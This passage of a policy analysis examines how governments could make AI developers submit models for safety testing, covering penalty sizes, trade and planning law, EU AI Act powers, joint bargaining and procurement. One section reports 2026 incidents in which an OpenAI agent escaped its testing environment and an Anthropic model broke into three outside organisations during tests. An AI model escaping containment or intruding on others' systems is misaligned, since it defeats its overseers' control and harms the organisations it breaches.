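
### How large the penalty has to be

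A developer that thinks only about money will break a promise if the gain from doing so exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. To deter it, the penalty must be larger than the gain divided by that chance.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model will earn $20 million more profit a week than the old one. Skipping the test lets the developer launch four weeks earlier, which is worth $80 million. The test would also have a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault that takes ten weeks to fix. Avoiding that possible delay is worth another $20 million on average (0.1 × 10 × $20 million), so the total expected gain from skipping the test is $100 million.

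| How the developer breaks the promise | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| It never delivers the model | 100% | $100m |
| It delivers the model with some safeguards still on | 80% | $125m |
| It delivers a weaker version | 25% | $400m |

The host could reach these sums by withholding power. At the Carnegie rates of about $178 million for a three-month delay and $550 million for a year's, delaying the second 100 megawatts by three months would be enough for the first two breaches, while the weaker version would take eight or nine months. These figures assume that officials always act on what they find. If they waive half the penalties, as South Korea did with its late satellite, each penalty has to double.

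Suppose the contract values the testing obligation at $10 million, roughly what the staff and computing might cost, and copies India's 5 per cent penalty. The developer would pay $500,000 for a breach that gained it $100 million. Even if the host caught every breach, the penalty would be 200 times too small. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the contract would have to value the obligation at $2.5 billion or more for a 5 per cent penalty to deter a breach.

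The penalty needed to deter a breach depends partly on when testing takes place. If the testers work while the developer is preparing its launch anyway, the four weeks cost it nothing and its gain from breaking the agreement falls to $20 million. At an 80 per cent chance of detection, a $25 million penalty is then enough. In a close race, if each week is worth $100 million, the gain is $500 million and the penalty has to be $625 million, more than the developer would lose from a year's delay to 100 megawatts.

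The host also runs out of megawatts to withhold. If the developer releases a major model every four months, two further stages cover only two releases. Splitting the 300 megawatts into twelve steps of 25, one for each release, would cover four years. A year's delay to one step would cost the developer about $137 million, so an 80 per cent chance of that delay means an expected loss of about $110 million, just above the $100 million gain. But the site would then take four years to reach full power, and a rival host that offered everything at once would look much better.

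After that, the host could suspend only yearly benefits. Britain's electricity discount in Scotland would be worth roughly $60 million a year to a 300-megawatt site. Losing it for a year would deter a developer that stood to gain $20 million by breaking a promise, but not one that stood to gain $100 million.

The calculation leaves out what the developer gains from being tested and the reputation it loses by refusing. It also assumes that the developer loses money when power arrives late. If the developer rents from an operator, the operator bears that loss unless their lease passes it on to the developer.

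### Trade rules on purchases

International law regulates offsets mostly when a government is buying something. The World Trade Organization's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement*, which binds about 50 WTO members, forbids them to seek or enforce offsets in the purchases it covers. It defines an offset as any condition that encourages local development or improves the balance of payments, including requirements for local content, investment or technology licensing. Collins's *Government Procurement with Strings Attached* describes ending such practices as one of the agreement's most important and most overlooked aims.

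Arms offsets survive partly because the agreement has an exception for national security, and partly because some buyers, including India and South Africa, never joined. EU countries are also restricted by the EU's procurement rules, which they can depart from for arms only to protect essential security interests. The European Commission's *Guidance Note Offsets* requires them to justify each case separately, so a national rule that demands offsets for a whole category of contracts is unlawful. According to a summary published by the European Parliament, the Commission considers offsets discriminatory, thinks they should disappear rapidly, and found that most of the countries concerned had abolished or revised their rules. Practice has been looser than the law, and according to the French think tank IRIS (2026), the governments, companies and Commission officials who had to apply the EU's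 defence procurement directive received it poorly.

A host can still attach a testing condition to a data centre incentive, because the WTO agreement generally excludes land, grants, loans, guarantees and tax incentives. Even in a covered purchase, a safety test would be hard to call an offset, because it does nothing for local industry. Requiring the developer to license its model to a local company would be much closer to an offset.

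### Rules on incentives and permits

Other trade rules do apply to incentives. The WTO's agreement on investment measures bars governments from making a benefit conditional on buying local goods. The Data Centre Covenant's preference for British suppliers is therefore harder to justify under that agreement than a safety test would be.

Many investment treaties also ban performance requirements, which are conditions a government imposes on a foreign company's investment. Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan all belong to the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that bars members from requiring investors to transfer technology or proprietary knowledge to someone in their territory. The agreement is more lenient about conditions on an "advantage", such as a subsidy, and mainly prohibits those that involve local content or trade balancing. A testing term therefore looks fairly safe when attached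 to an electricity discount, but more like a requirement when attached to a permit that every builder needs. The form of access also matters, because a developer that lets testers use the model on its own servers has arguably transferred nothing, while one that hands over the weights may have transferred its most valuable technology.

Planning law is the clearest obstacle. In England, a condition on planning permission must serve a planning purpose and relate fairly to the development. In *Wright v Resilient Energy Severndale* (2019), the Supreme Court upheld the quashing of permission for a wind turbine because the council had treated the developer's promised donations to a community fund as a reason to grant it. An AI model's behaviour has even less to do with land use than those donations did. American courts similarly require a connection between a condition on a building permit and the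 effects of the building.

A British government would therefore do better to put the testing terms in a separate contract for something it can choose to give, such as public land, finance or a discount. Offering priority for grid connections is legally less certain, because ministers must use a power for the purpose Parliament gave it, and a court might doubt that Parliament allowed them to reserve connections to obtain model tests. New legislation would settle the question, but it would take time, and a government that has to legislate anyway could require the tests instead.

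### What European law can already require

The European Union has used legislation. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, whether or not they have a data centre there. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date of the detailed evaluation rules.

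*Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets the office evaluate a model to check whether a company is complying, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk at European level, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Under *Article 101*, also published by the Commission, a company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

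For a developer with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million. In the invented example above, the expected fine would exceed the $100 million gain if the developer thought it had more than an 11 per cent chance of paying the maximum. Fines must be proportionate, so the fine for a first refusal might be far smaller, but none of the arms buyers described so far could make a comparable threat.

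Under *Article 93*, the Commission can also ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict the sale of its model, or withdraw the model. If the company offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them binding. The result is much like a negotiated safety agreement, except that it is backed by the fine and the government doesn't offer a grid connection in return. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, if an initial look at the evidence suggests that the company has broken the law.

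The Commission does not routinely test each model before release. To evaluate a model, it needs a reason, must first consult a board of member states, and must explain its request to the company. Before it imposes a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. Staffing may limit it further. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that only 40 people in the office worked on AI safety shortly before the powers took effect. Enforcement was also slow to arrive, since the EU adopted the law in June 2024, more than two years before anyone could enforce these parts of it.

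### The first cases and the research exemption

The AI Office first used these powers over two incidents from the summer of 2026. One was the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment. In the other, an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientists on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page.

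*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations in December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. It had evidently not yet used its power to demand access to either company's models over the incidents.

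Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Apollo Research notes that the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

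The text supports both sides. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's Code of Practice applies that duty to a model's whole life, including before its release. The duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. But an escape during a test is a very clear example of "testing".

Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, proposes that the Act apply once a company starts using a model for its own work, such as writing code or training other models, unless the company built and used that model solely for scientific research. Earlier experiments would stay exempt. This is sensible as policy, but Pistillo treats it as an open question, and the Act's wording complicates it. The Act refers to putting an AI "system" into service for a company's own use in the Union, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing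 them on the market. An American company using an unreleased model in California could argue that it has done neither.

European law is least certain about the models that testers most want to see. A contract has an advantage here because the host government can name those models in it without waiting for a court to interpret an exemption. Law is better in almost every other respect. It applies to developers that don't want a data centre, it stays in force after a data centre has all its power, and a government can use it without giving up scarce electricity. A smaller country that copied European law would, like Australia, have a weaker threat.

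### Bargaining together

Host countries could strengthen their position by asking for the same terms. Suppose a developer values a site in one country at $100 million more than its next-best option, in a second country, and regards the testing terms as a $150 million burden. It would choose the second country if only the first asked for testing, but would choose the first and accept the tests if both did.

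But the group has to include every host that the developer would find acceptable, which for many projects means the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China had 14 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. They compare a coordinated bloc of hosts to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, but Washington would lead the coalition they favour. That coalition could agree common rules on reporting incidents, but it would be poorly placed to resist an American request to keep models from foreign testers. A group without the United States would have most influence over developers that need capacity abroad.

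The same group could make testing less of a burden. Developers would have good reason to refuse if each of six hosts wanted its own 20 days of testing, but they would do the work only once if one institute tested the model and the other five accepted its results. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also suggest that allies fast-track one another's infrastructure investments, and members could reserve that fast track for developers that had signed the common testing agreement. Heim and colleagues similarly think that oversight of computing providers will work only if several countries adopt it, because AI work can otherwise move to a more lenient country. Each member would still be tempted to offer a quiet exemption when a large project was at stake.

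### Conditions on government purchases

Governments also buy AI, which avoids two of the problems with data centre deals. The seller is often the developer, which controls the model, and the government keeps paying every month, so it always has a payment to withhold. A health ministry could refuse to use any model that the national testing institute had not examined.

Government contracts may be too small to deter a breach. If a government spends $50 million a year with a developer and would suspend the whole contract after a breach, an 80 per cent chance of detection gives the developer an expected loss of $40 million. That exceeds the $20 million gain from skipping a test that runs alongside launch preparations, but is well short of a $100 million gain. Three governments each spending that much and acting together would raise the expected loss to $120 million. But suspending the contracts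 would also cut off the governments' own staff, who might depend on the model by then.

Procurement law in Britain and the EU also sets a limit, because the criteria for awarding a contract must relate to what the government is buying. Testing the model that the health ministry will use clearly qualifies, and testing each update before it reaches the ministry probably does too. Demanding to examine every unreleased model the company has, including ones it may never sell, would be much harder to justify. If the ministry buys through a cloud company, as many do, the contract is again with a firm that may not control the model.
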